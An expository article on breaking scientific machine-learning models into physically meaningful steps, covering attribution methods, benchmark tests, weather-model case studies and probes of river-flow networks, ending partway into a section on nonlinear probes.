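# Breaking a deep scientific machine-learning model's decision process into steps a scientist can follow

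## What scientific machine-learning models compute and what counts as a step

Scientific machine learning (SciML) trains models on scientific data or equations to predict, simulate or infer properties of a natural or engineered system. Researchers use these models to forecast weather, simulate fluids and estimate how a material or a protein will behave. Some are in routine use. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one, AIFS-ENS, as an operational forecasting system, and by December 2026 had started running an experimental offshoot for forecasts up to six weeks ahead, according to ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026).

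Most of these models are deep neural networks. Engineers choose a network's general shape, and training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs match the examples. Nobody writes down the intermediate calculations, so a meteorologist can have all of those numbers in a file and still be unable to say how the network gets from today's pressure map to tomorrow's. A decomposition explains this by dividing the computation, from input to output, into connected steps that a scientist can name and check.

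### The request for steps

In January 2018, the US Department of Energy held a workshop on scientific machine learning that drew more than 120 experts from national laboratories, universities, industry and government. The resulting report, *Basic Research Needs Workshop for Scientific Machine Learning* (Baker, Lee and colleagues, 2019), set out six priority research directions, the second of which was interpretability. In section 2.2 (Thrust B), Baker, Lee and colleagues ask whether anyone can explain how a model's input, operation and output are related, and call for research that would split a complex model's decision process into "human-meaningful and human-manageable steps". Such steps might connect the network's abstract representations to known laws, such as those of physics, or to concepts that people can interpret.

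Physical understanding has traditionally been the basis of modelling, and users trust a prediction when they are convinced that the model accounts for the right things. Baker and colleagues list variables such as temperature, pressure and density, parameters such as inflows and reaction rates, and laws such as the balance of heat and mass. A user can read all of these off the equations of a very simple model, but nobody can do so with a deep network. Baker and colleagues therefore judge deep networks insufficient for safety-critical uses, however well they perform.

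Checking a model's outputs only partly solves this problem. Developers of an image classifier can compare its outputs with known answers, but in materials discovery or high-energy physics, the interesting cases are those where no one knows the answer beforehand. The route to the answer is then one of the few things left to examine. Users can also be convinced and still be wrong, so the steps have to be testable as well as easy to read.

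### A river and its snow

Suppose a model forecasts a mountain river's daily flow from each day's precipitation and air temperature. Snow that falls in January reaches the river in May. The inputs don't include the amount of snow on the mountain, but the model needs that information to forecast the May flood correctly. If its forecasts are good, it must store information about the amount of snow, or a substitute for it, over those months.

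Hydrologists build conventional models around such hidden stores. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, write the general form as two equations:

Sₜ = f(Iₜ, Sₜ₋₁)

Oₜ = g(Iₜ, Sₜ)

Here Iₜ is the weather on day t, Sₜ is the state of the river basin (its snow, soil water and groundwater) and Oₜ is the flow. Each function has its own parameters. In a conventional model, a hydrologist writes f and g by hand. A neural network learns both functions through training, and its counterpart of S is a list of numbers without names or units. Kratzert and colleagues trained a real network of this kind, with five weather inputs rather than two, and found a memory cell whose value rose and fell with the snowpack.

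### Inside the network

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The weights are among the network's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The lists held by the hidden layers, those between input and output, are the activations, and they change with every input. The river model has the same parameters in January as in May, so any information it holds about this year's snow must be in its activations. Snow is an intermediate quantity here because the model computes it on the way to the flow, but neither receives it as input nor returns it as output.

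The network in the Kratzert study is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a set of memory cells. *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, a 2019 paper on the same type of network, compares these cells to the state vector of a traditional dynamical model and considers them suited to slow processes such as the build-up and melting of snow. On each day a cell follows the rule

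new value = forget gate × old value + input gate × update

where the gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the day's weather and its own previous output. A snowpack obeys something very similar: today's snow is yesterday's snow plus snowfall minus melt. The resemblance is encouraging, but it leaves a good deal open. The network could express melt by lowering the forget gate, which removes a fraction of the store, or by a negative update, which removes an amount. It could also spread the snow over several cells and mix it with soil moisture. Training rewards accurate flow, and any of these arrangements may deliver it.

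Many larger SciML models share a layout called encode-process-decode. *Learning to Simulate Complex Physics with Graph Networks* (Sanchez-Gonzalez, Godwin and colleagues, 2020) used it to simulate water, sand and a viscous goop as thousands of particles. The encoder turns information about each particle, such as its recent velocities and material, into a list of 128 numbers, and links particles that are close together. The processor then runs several rounds of message passing, in which each particle's list is updated using its neighbours' lists. The decoder converts each list into an acceleration, from which a standard numerical rule calculates the particle's next velocity and position. A physicist can read the model's inputs and outputs because they have physical units, but the 128 numbers in between have no units.

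Weather models use the encoder-processor-decoder layout at a much larger scale. GraphCast (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022), built at Google DeepMind, takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, each with 227 variables at more than a million grid points. Its encoder maps them onto a mesh of 40,962 nodes, 16 processor layers pass messages across the mesh, and the decoder returns the change over the next six hours. Repeating this 40 times, with each prediction fed back in as input, gives a ten-day forecast. In one sense the forecast is already divided into steps, because every six-hour state is a weather map that a forecaster can inspect. The difficulty is in following the computation between one map and the next, which has 36.7 million parameters and is hardly manageable for a human.

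### Kinds of model

Four names for SciML models recur in the literature, and they can overlap because each describes a different property. For example, a *surrogate* is a trained model used in place of a slower numerical simulation. A *graph network*, such as the particle simulator or GraphCast, represents a system as nodes joined by edges, and it can also be a surrogate.

A *physics-informed neural network* differs in how researchers train it. The network takes a position (and usually a time) and returns the solution of a differential equation there, and the training objective contains the equation itself. *Beyond Residuals* (2026) gives the standard form, which in simplified notation is

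loss = w₁ · mean |R|² + w₂ · mean |B|² + w₃ · mean |u − data|²

R is the amount by which the network's output u fails to satisfy the equation at chosen points, B is the same for the boundary conditions, and the last term measures the misfit to any observations. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between these terms, and results are known to be sensitive to them. A network trained this way need not compute in physical steps, because the loss penalises outputs that break the law but doesn't constrain how the hidden layers produce lawful ones.

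*Physics foundation models* are so called because developers train one large network on many physical systems and later adapt it to particular tasks. Walrus, from the research group Polymathic AI, has 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on nineteen scenarios, from astrophysics and plasma physics to acoustics. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) describe an encoder and a decoder with 40 processing blocks between them. In the one layer they studied, Walrus has 2,816 activations at each of 1,024 positions in a two-dimensional flow, which gives nearly three million numbers where a scientist might look for a quantity such as vorticity.

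### What counts as a step

From here on, a step means a stated operation with a stated input and output. In a decomposition, the output of each step feeds the next until the chain reaches the model's prediction. The field has not agreed on a firmer definition. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that researchers who reverse-engineer networks still share no formal definition of a "mechanistic description". In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) define a similar concept, a mechanism, as a set of entities with their properties, paired with a function through which those entities change. For the snowpack, the entities are snow, precipitation and temperature, and the function is the daily update.

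A step needs more than an input, an operation and an output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats a network's activations as variables in a causal graph whose arrows follow the order of computation. On this view, every network already has a perfect decomposition, the full list of its multiplications and additions. Each item has an exact input, operation and output, but the list is useless to a hydrologist. The paper therefore describes an explanation as a simpler stand-in for the network, designed to answer a chosen set of causal questions about it. In the Department of Energy's wording, "manageable" similarly limits the number and size of the steps, and "meaningful" means that a scientist recognises their quantities.

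For the river model, a decomposition could look like this:

| Step | Input | Operation | Output | Known law or concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the precipitation | Precipitation, temperature | Count it as snow below 0 °C, otherwise as rain | Snowfall, rainfall | Freezing point of water |
| Melt | Temperature, yesterday's snow | Melt a fixed depth per degree above 0 °C, up to all the snow there is | Meltwater | Heat needed to melt ice |
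| Update the store | Yesterday's snow, snowfall, meltwater | Add snowfall, subtract meltwater | Today's snow | Conservation of mass |
| Release | Rainfall, meltwater, water in the soil | Fill the soil, pass on the excess with a delay | River flow | Water balance of the basin |

The snow calculation can be done by hand. Suppose snow melts at 4 millimetres of water per day for each degree above 0 °C. On a January day at −8 °C with 15 millimetres of precipitation, the snow store grows by 15 millimetres and no water reaches the river. On a dry May day at 5 °C with 300 millimetres in the store, 20 millimetres melt and the river rises without rain.

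The table so far describes a textbook snow model. It is a decomposition of the network only if the network actually computes these quantities in its activations. A different network could add up all precipitation from November onwards and release the total from April. In most years its forecasts would be about as good, and the table would fit its behaviour. But in a year when a warm January melted the snow early, it would predict a spring flood that never came. Such failures show why a decomposition should be *faithful*, meaning that its steps are the ones the model uses. A full account of the river model would therefore give, for each row, the quantity's location in the activations, the evidence that the flow depends on it, and the domain of validity, which is the range of conditions over which the rule holds. For example, a melt rule based only on air temperature misses the snow that strong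 sun can remove on days below freezing.

### Structure and scientific content

Writers on machine learning often use "interpretable" and "explainable" as synonyms, but *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) distinguishes them. A model is *interpretable* if a person can follow, at least roughly, what happens inside it between input and output. Interpretability concerns structure and requires no knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity, for example, would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant. A model is *explainable* if a person can map that interpretation onto existing knowledge in the relevant science.

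A mathematician who knows no hydrology could interpret part of the river network. She might find that one memory cell rises with precipitation on cold days and falls on warm ones, and that the output rises as the cell falls. When a hydrologist recognises that the cell represents water stored in snow and works out how many millimetres one unit stands for, that part of the network becomes explainable. Interpretation has to come first, because domain knowledge can only be applied to a part or behaviour that someone has identified. Interpretation without explanation is common, both in machine learning and elsewhere. For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos with simple formulas whose parameters they understand well, but Gambhir and colleagues point out that nobody can explain why the profiles have that shape.

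A useful step needs both scientific content and an operation. "The network accounts for snow" describes no operation, so no one can work out from it what the model will do in a warm January. "This cell falls by 0.2 on warm days" does describe one, but a hydrologist can't compare it with snow gauge measurements without knowing what the cell represents.

Not every application needs steps in this detail. Gambhir and colleagues argue that a surrogate can remain largely opaque if it reproduces the original simulation and someone has tested where it breaks down. This seems right, and it narrows the Department of Energy's argument somewhat, because comparison with the original simulation can replace much of the inspection when that simulation contains the right variables and laws. The river model learned from gauge records instead of a simulation, so there is nothing to compare it with for a winter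 warmer than any on record. Gambhir and colleagues also advise scientists to decide in advance how they will act on an interpretation, because almost any finding is easy to rationalise afterwards. For example, the hydrologist would decide beforehand whether to stop using the model if no trace of snow turned up in it.

### Three routes to a decomposition

One route is to analyse the trained network as it stands. For the river model, researchers would record the activations over many winters, look for a quantity that behaves like snow, and then alter it during a run to see whether the flow responds. The great advantage of this approach is that it studies the model people actually use. Posner and colleagues object that such work interprets the model and not the world. In their view, networks often predict well without containing the mechanisms scientists hope to find, so the organisation has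 to be introduced during training. This objection is strong if the goal is to discover new hydrology, but weaker against the Department of Energy's request, which was about understanding the model. For that purpose, learning that the river network does not represent snow would be very useful, even if disappointing.

Researchers can also replace parts of the network with formulas. They would collect the inputs and outputs of the part that seems to handle snow, then use symbolic regression, which searches over both the form of a formula and its constants, to find a short expression that reproduces them. If the search returned something like the melt rule in the table, they could substitute the formula for that part of the network and run the forecasts again. The formula is a readable step, but strictly it belongs to the new, hybrid model. How well it describes the original network depends on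 how closely the two models agree, including in weather not used to fit the formula.

The remaining approach is to build the model from physical steps from the start, which sometimes makes it less accurate. A hydrologist would write an equation for the stored snow into the model and leave only the melt rate, or the soil's response, to be learned in training. Nobody then has to search for the snow, because the model has a variable for it, but that variable may no longer represent snow accurately after training. If wind carries snow out of the real basin and the equations have no term for wind, training may well compensate by distorting the melt rate, and the value labelled "melt" will then include some of the wind's effect.

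## Tracing a prediction back to its inputs

The easiest way to start analysing a trained network is to pick one prediction and work out which inputs it depended on. For the river model, a hydrologist might take a flood on 20 May and compute a score for the precipitation and temperature of every day before it. High scores for the January snowfalls would be reassuring. If nearly all of the total score came from a drizzle two days earlier, something would probably be wrong. These scores are called attributions. There are many ways to calculate them, and different methods can give different scores even for a function with two inputs, which is small enough to check by hand.

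### Scoring the inputs of a product

Take y = x₁ · x₂ at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, so that y = 6. The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one input changes:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

For the product, the gradient is 3 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, so raising x₁ by 0.01 raises y by 0.03. These gradients measure how sensitive y is to each input, not how much of the 6 each input contributed.

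Multiplying each gradient by its input, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ, gives a score in the units of the output. Here the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 for x₁ and 3 × 2 = 6 for x₂. They total 12, twice the output of 6, because the gradient is steeper at (2, 3) than on the way there from zero.

*Integrated gradients* corrects for this. It starts from a reference input, the baseline b, moves in a straight line to the actual input x, and averages the gradient along the way:

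IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The line from the baseline (0, 0) passes through the points (2t, 3t). The gradient for x₁ is 3t, which averages 1.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. For x₂, the average is 1 and the distance is 3, which also gives 3. The scores now add up to 6.

The averaging also matters in the river example. Suppose 10 millimetres of snow remain on a 5 °C day, when the melt rule of 4 millimetres per degree could melt 20. All the snow melts, and a slightly warmer day would melt no more, so the gradient for temperature is zero even though warmth caused the melt. Integrated gradients, with a temperature baseline of 0 °C and the snow held fixed, attributes all 10 millimetres of melt to temperature.

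*Shapley values* come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised them to divide a team's winnings among its members. All inputs start at the baseline and switch to their actual values one at a time. An input's score is the change in output when it switches, averaged over every possible order:

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

S runs over the sets of inputs that leave out i, n is the number of inputs, and v(S) is the output with the inputs in S at their actual values and the rest at the baseline. In the product, the input switched first changes nothing because the other is still zero, so the input switched second is credited with all 6. Averaging over the two orders gives each input 3. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets to evaluate, so for an input as large as a weather map, researchers have to estimate the average from a sample.

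### The baseline is part of the question

A baseline of (1, 1), where y = 1, gives different values. Switching x₁ first raises y from 1 to 2, and switching x₂ next raises it from 2 to 6. In the other order, x₂ raises y from 1 to 3 and x₁ raises it from 3 to 6. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and that of x₂ is (4 + 2)/2 = 3.

| Method | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
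| Gradient × (input − baseline) | 6 and 6 | 3 and 4 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
| Change in y to explain | 6 | 5 |

Both columns use the same function and input, and both pairs of Shapley values are correct, but they divide up different changes in y. With a baseline of (0, 0), y rises from 0 to 6, and the two inputs get equal credit because y stays at zero until both have moved. With a baseline of (1, 1), y rises from 1 to 6, and x₂ gets more credit because it has moved further. An attribution is therefore incomplete without a stated baseline.

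For the river, comparing against a baseline with no precipitation explains why there is any water at all, while comparing against an average winter explains why this flood was larger than usual. A hydrologist would normally want the second explanation. Temperature needs particular care because gradient times input always uses zero as its baseline, even when zero is not a meaningful reference point. On a day at exactly 0 °C, temperature gets a score of zero if the data are in Celsius and possibly a very large one if they are in kelvin. Climate researchers often avoid this problem by training on anomalies (departures from the average for the time of year), so that zero means ordinary conditions.

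### Passing relevance back through the layers

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) works through the network itself, so it can't score a bare formula such as x₁ · x₂. It starts with the output value and divides it among the neurons of the previous layer in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this down to the inputs. The basic rule is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ · xᵢ

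where xᵢ is the value of neuron i, wᵢⱼ is the weight connecting it to neuron j in the layer above, zⱼ is everything that neuron j receives (including its constant term), and Rⱼ is the relevance already assigned to j. The ratio becomes enormous when zⱼ is close to zero. Some variants therefore add a small constant to the denominator, and others keep only the positive contributions.

Toms, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff brought the method to climate science in *Physically Interpretable Neural Networks for the Geosciences* (2019; journal version 2020). They trained a small network, with two hidden layers of eight neurons, to tell El Niño months from La Niña months, the warm and cool phases of a cycle in the tropical Pacific, using global maps of sea-surface temperature. It classified all 654 training months and all 168 test months correctly. For El Niño months, the relevance lay mainly in the tropical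 Pacific, and it was further east for an eastern Pacific El Niño in 1998 than for a central Pacific one in 1987.

The map's emphasis on the east-central tropical Pacific is unsurprising. The labels came from an index that averages temperature anomalies in a box there, so a network that reproduces them almost has to depend on that region. The patch of relevance in the North Pacific is more interesting, because the index doesn't include that area. Temperatures there are known to correlate with the tropical signal, and Toms and colleagues suggest that this explains the patch. If they are right, the map may correctly show what the network uses and still be misleading about what El Niño is.

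In a harder test, the network predicted whether a location on the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than normal about 60 days later, and it was right 67% of the time. The relevance was mostly in the tropical Pacific at long lead times and shifted to the North Pacific closer to the event, which agrees with earlier research on how the two regions affect the coast.

Toms and colleagues used an LRP rule that keeps only positive contributions, and cautioned that it was poorly suited to regression, where a scientist wants to know which inputs lowered the output. For example, suppose a small network computes y = A − B + C, where the hidden neurons are A = x₁, B = 3x₁ and C = x₂. With x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, y is 3, and x₁ has lowered it by 2. The basic rule correctly assigns −2 to x₁ and 5 to x₂. The positive-only rule ignores B and splits the output of 3 between A and C in the ratio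 1 to 5, so x₁ gets a score of +0.5 and appears to have raised the output.

### Tests with a known answer

In most applications, scientists judge a map by whether it looks right to them. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, objected that this is subjective. A person may find it sensible when the map for a cat photograph highlights the ears, but that doesn't prove the network used them. So they built a problem in which the true attribution is known:

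y = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

Each x is the sea-surface temperature anomaly in one of 458 grid cells, and each C is a different bent line through zero with five break points. With a baseline of zero, the true contribution of cell i is exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ). They generated a million artificial temperature maps with the spatial correlations of the real ocean and trained a network on 900,000 of them. On the remaining 100,000, the network explained just over 99% of the variance in y, compared with 65% for a linear regression. High accuracy is essential because a poor network's attribution map could be wrong even if the attribution method worked correctly.

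Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the basic LRP rule all produced maps whose correlation with the truth averaged about 0.8. Occlusion, which sets one input to zero and records the change in output, did equally well. The plain gradient averaged almost zero. This is expected, since the slope of a bent line at one point is a poor guide to its height there, so a gradient map can't be read as a map of contributions. The positive-only LRP rule made the mistake described above, in one example marking the entire Atlantic as raising the output when it had lowered it.

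Gradients can also be noisy. Suppose a network has learned f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). Its output is never more than 0.01 away from x, so accuracy tests would not reveal a problem, but its gradient swings between −9 and 11. A common remedy is to average the gradients over many slightly perturbed copies of the input. In the benchmark, this smoothed gradient still had almost zero correlation with the truth, because the average remains a measure of slope.

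The 0.8 needs careful interpretation. The benchmark's output is a sum of separate terms, so no input changes the effect of another. It therefore can't test how a method divides credit between inputs that are multiplied together, and moisture and wind in a storm are likely to interact in this way. The agreement between methods is also partly mathematical. Mamalakis and colleagues note that gradient times input and the basic LRP rule are equivalent in the type of network they used. A follow-up, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), extended the approach to networks that take images as input, using a synthetic classification task designed to test whether methods recover the sign of each contribution.

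### What the model uses and what settles the answer

The North Pacific patch in the El Niño map raises a problem that *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) has since measured in a larger comparison. The paper distinguishes two things a map might show, *sensitive patterns*, which are the inputs that most influence a particular model's prediction, and *decisive patterns*, which are the inputs that determine the right answer according to the science, whatever model is used. The final version was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 under a slightly different title.

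The comparison covers geometric deep learning, in which a network receives points in space, such as the atoms of a molecule or the hits in a particle detector. Zhu and colleagues tested 13 methods on three network designs and four datasets, with ten random seeds for each. In every dataset, the decisive points are known. In one, the task is to detect whether a collision produced a particle that decayed into two muons, and the decisive points are the detector hits those muons left. Eight of the methods, including integrated gradients, analyse a model that has already been trained. The other five add a component that selects important points and train it together with the model.

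For sensitive patterns, the score (out of 100) rises if deleting the selected points spoils the model's predictions and keeping only those points preserves them. For decisive patterns, the score measures how well the ranking of points separates the decisive ones from the rest, and a random ranking is expected to score 50. On the muon task with one of the designs, a search method called SubgraphX scored 92 for sensitive patterns but only 63 for decisive ones. It found points that mattered to the model, but many of them were not muon hits. The best built-in method, LRI-Gaussian, scored 93 for decisive patterns.

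Zhu and colleagues then skipped the attribution methods and tested how much the models depended on the truly decisive points. The dependence was generally low and varied a lot between random seeds, even though some models were up to 98% accurate. Correlated inputs make this possible. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the training data, then y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = (x₁ + x₂)/2 fit equally well, and training may arrive at any of them. Their gradients are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). Each gradient is correct for its own model, but a scientist can't tell from any of them which input matters in nature.

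Training choices can affect which inputs a network relies on. Toms and colleagues penalised large weights so that their network would rely on more of the ocean. In the example with equal inputs, such a penalty favours the weights (½, ½). Some of a relevance map's smoothness may therefore come from the penalty rather than the climate.

Averaging helps with part of this. When Zhu and colleagues combined the maps from ten separately trained models, scores for decisive patterns rose by 7% to 13% on average, depending on the dataset. In an extreme case, the method PGExplainer's score rose from 50 to 95 on a molecular task. Repeating a method on a single model with different seeds helped much less, so most of the variation came from differences between the models. But the averaged map describes the chemistry better than it describes any of the ten networks. Someone deciding whether to trust a particular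 network needs that network's own map, including the parts that make no chemical sense.

Methods also give conflicting results for the same trained models. On the molecular task with a design called Point Transformer, integrated gradients scored 84 for decisive patterns, while a method called GNNExplainer scored 26, which is worse than random. For sensitive patterns, the scores were 73 and 28. A chemist who didn't know the right answer would have two contradictory explanations, but could still use the deletion test, which needs only the model and its predictions. The test is imperfect because a molecule with atoms deleted may be unlike anything in the training data. Shapley values have the same weakness when inputs are correlated. Mixing a real January's precipitation with a baseline's temperatures can produce heavy snowfall at 15 °C, and the river network's output for such weather means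 very little.

### Two storms

Weather forecasting has an advantage over most fields, because physics-based models can supply a map of how an outcome depends on earlier conditions, which can be compared with the machine-learning model's. An earlier study calculated how the winds of Cyclone Xynthia, which killed more than 50 people in Europe in February 2010, depended on conditions 36 hours before. It used an adjoint, a linearised version of a physical weather model that works backwards from an outcome to the initial conditions. Higgs (2026) points out that the adjoint is closely related to the gradient that machine-learning researchers compute.

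In *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?*, Baño-Medina, Sengupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the calculation with a neural network, the Spherical Fourier Neural Operator (SFNO). The network forecasts 73 variables six hours ahead, so they ran it six times in a row to produce a 36-hour forecast. They then computed the gradient of the wind's kinetic energy over the Bay of Biscay with respect to every initial value. The resulting map closely resembled the adjoint's. Both maps showed a narrow filament of moisture stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal, and both indicated that a sharper moisture contrast there would strengthen the wind. The network's map was coarser, with lower peaks.

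They also tested the map by nudging the initial conditions in the direction of the gradient and running the forecast again. The nudges were comparable to ordinary measurement error (at most about 1 °C or 1 metre per second). Kinetic energy in the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². Reversing the nudge lowered it by about as much. Applying the same nudge 20 degrees further west, in a region of low sensitivity, changed the forecast very little.

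This is some of the best evidence that an attribution map of a large SciML model can be physically meaningful. But the comparison with the adjoint was by eye, because the two models differ in their variables, resolution and starting data. The map also showed sensitivity at high altitudes that Baño-Medina and colleagues could not connect to any physical principle and suspect is spurious. The network depended so strongly on geopotential (roughly, the height of the pressure surfaces) that its influence partly masked that of the other variables. Geopotential is closely tied to temperature and pressure, so this may be another case of correlated inputs. When the nudged forecasts strengthened the wind, the surface pressure changed less than in the physical model, which suggests that the network has not fully learned how the variables constrain one another.

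Plain gradients are the right tool for deciding where aircraft should take extra measurements before a storm. They measure how sensitive the forecast is to each area, and a small error in a sensitive area grows into a large forecast error. CW3E (2025), the Californian research centre that led the Xynthia work, wants to use gradient maps this way.

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, applied LRP to a small version of Aurora, a foundation model for the atmosphere. For the Great Storm of October 1987, they started from the activations for Europe in the model's most compressed layer and passed the relevance back to the inputs. The relevance was concentrated around the head of the cyclone and along its fronts. On a calm day, 1 January 2020, it followed fixed geography such as the mountains of Scandinavia.

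To check the map, they masked the most relevant 1% of pixels in the North Atlantic region. This distorted the model's prediction of surface pressure 3.31 times as much as masking pixels at random. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the relevant pixels lay together in the middle of a deep storm, and masking any compact patch of the storm might distort the prediction by a similar amount. A stricter comparison would mask the pixels with the lowest pressure, which a forecaster could pick out without LRP. The calm-day map also seems to conflict with the conclusion that Aurora doesn't rely on geographical shortcuts. Kasteleyn and Lucic acknowledge that one storm is only a starting point.

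### Important inputs without an operation

Even a perfect attribution map would leave out most of what a decomposition needs. For example, the product x₁ · x₂ and the sum 1.5x₁ + x₂ both equal 6 at (2, 3). With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and Shapley values attribute 3 to each input in both cases. But doubling x₁ to 4 raises the product to 12 and the sum to only 9, and the map at (2, 3) doesn't show this difference.

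The river network has the same problem. The model that tracks snow and the one that only adds up winter precipitation would both give January's precipitation a high score for the May flood. Maps for many years can be more informative. If January's temperature always scores zero, even in winters with a thaw, then the network is not separating rain from snow, and the hydrologist can reject the snow table as a description of it. So attribution can rule out a decomposition, but when it doesn't, many other operations will also be compatible with the maps.

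Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, makes a related distinction between *what* data a model used and *how* it used them. He proposes that scientists compare what the model used with existing knowledge and investigate where the two differ, provided the maps are accurate and reproducible. A later version of the paper gives the example of heatwaves in Indochina, for which the network relies mainly on rising temperatures and less on high pressure and water vapour. A meteorologist would find that plausible but couldn't calculate a forecast from it. Mengaldo considers how the model used the data equally important, but thinks that recovering this in full is not practical today.

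Input maps also score only inputs, so they can't assign a value to the river network's internal representation of stored snow, however much the forecast depends on it. To study that representation, researchers have to examine the network's activations.

Kasteleyn and Lucic did this for Aurora in a simple way. They summarised the activations over the United States for each day of 2005 and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these summaries varied most. The main direction accounted for 24.1% of the variation and separated winter from summer, though spring and autumn overlapped. It barely changed when they resampled the days a thousand times. They also compared 17 stormy days from the hurricane season with 30 calm ones. The stormy days formed no distinct cluster, and the two groups partly overlapped even along the line joining their averages. This doesn't rule out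 a representation of storms in Aurora, because 17 days is a small sample, storms occur in different places, and averaging over a whole country blurs them. Principal component analysis also picks out whatever varies most, which in the atmosphere is the season. A quantity can be present in the activations without explaining much of their variation, and finding it usually requires testing for it specifically, as probes do.

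## Reading physical quantities from the hidden layers

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a known quantity from a network's activations. For the river network, a hydrologist would record the memory cells every day for several winters, collect snow measurements for the same days, and fit a formula that predicts the measurements from the cells. Fitting the formula doesn't change the network. If the formula also works for winters not used in the fitting, the cells must contain information about the snow.

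Most probes are linear:

ŝ = β₀ + β₁c₁ + β₂c₂ + … + βₙcₙ

Here c₁ to cₙ are the values of the memory cells, ŝ is the estimated snow, and the β's are fitted weights. A linear probe can find a quantity even when no single cell holds it. Suppose cell 1 holds the sum of snow and soil moisture, and cell 2 holds only soil moisture. With 30 millimetres of snow and 20 millimetres of soil moisture, the cells hold 50 and 20. Neither value equals the amount of snow, but a probe with weights of 1 and −1 recovers it, since 50 − 20 = 30.

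### Soil moisture and snow in British rivers

Hydrologists were looking inside neural networks long before probes became popular. In 2003, Wilby and colleagues matched the nodes of a small network to fast runoff, slow groundwater flow and soil saturation. Kratzert and colleagues compared cells one at a time in two river basins and found one that tracked snow.

In *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*, Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) used all the cells together and covered 669 basins in Great Britain. They trained one LSTM to predict flow from a year of daily precipitation, temperature and potential evapotranspiration (the water that plants and soil would lose if there were plenty of it), plus 21 fixed attributes of each basin, such as soil type. The training data did not include soil moisture or snow depth.

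They then fitted linear probes for soil moisture at four depths and for snow. The target values came from ERA5-Land, a reconstruction of past land conditions made by running a physical model on observed weather. They gave each probe a single set of weights for all its basins, reasoning that a general representation of soil moisture should work the same way everywhere. A penalty pushed uninformative weights to zero.

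| Quantity | Median correlation r | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Soil moisture, 0–7 cm | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soil moisture, 7–28 cm | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Soil moisture, 28–100 cm | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Soil moisture, 100–289 cm | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Snow depth (33 snowy basins) | 0.84 | 0.71 |

The right-hand column matters because correlation is easy to confuse with R², the share of the variation that a probe explains:

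R² = 1 − Σ(s − ŝ)² / Σ(s − s̄)²

where s is the true value and s̄ is its average. If the true values are 10, 20 and 30 and the probe gives 30, 40 and 50, the correlation is a perfect 1. But R² is 1 − 1200/200 = −5, which is worse than guessing the average every time. R² can never exceed r². The abstract of the Lees paper reports R² above 0.8, but the results are correlations, and only one of the five passes 0.8 when squared. The paper also equates the snow correlation of 0.84 with 84% of the variance, when the correct figure is at most 71%.

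The soil probes tracked changes in soil moisture in each basin but often missed its average level. In one basin with unusually dry soil, the Burn at Burnham Overy, the estimates stayed near the national average. A hydrologist could use such a probe to tell whether the soil was drier than last month, but not how much water it held.

When Lees and colleagues fitted the snow probe to all 669 basins, the penalty drove every weight to zero, because snow matters in only 33 of them. When they fitted it to those 33, using the same LSTM, the probe worked well, and one of the cells it relied on most barely changed in summer. A probe that finds nothing may therefore reflect a poor choice of examples, which matters for the hydrologist who plans to reject the river model if it contains no trace of snow.

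British soil is wet in winter and dry in summer, so a probe that recovered only the time of year would predict soil moisture fairly well. Lees and colleagues ran two controls. In one, the probe had to predict one basin's soil moisture from another basin's cells. In the other, they shifted the data in time. Accuracy fell in both cases, which suggests that the cells hold information about a particular place and date. A shift of exactly one year is the most demanding version of the second control because it preserves the season and changes only the weather.

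### What a probe can learn by itself

A probe can be a small neural network instead of a linear model, and it will usually fit better. But the network may compute the physical quantity itself from simpler information in the activations, in which case its accuracy is weak evidence about the model under study.

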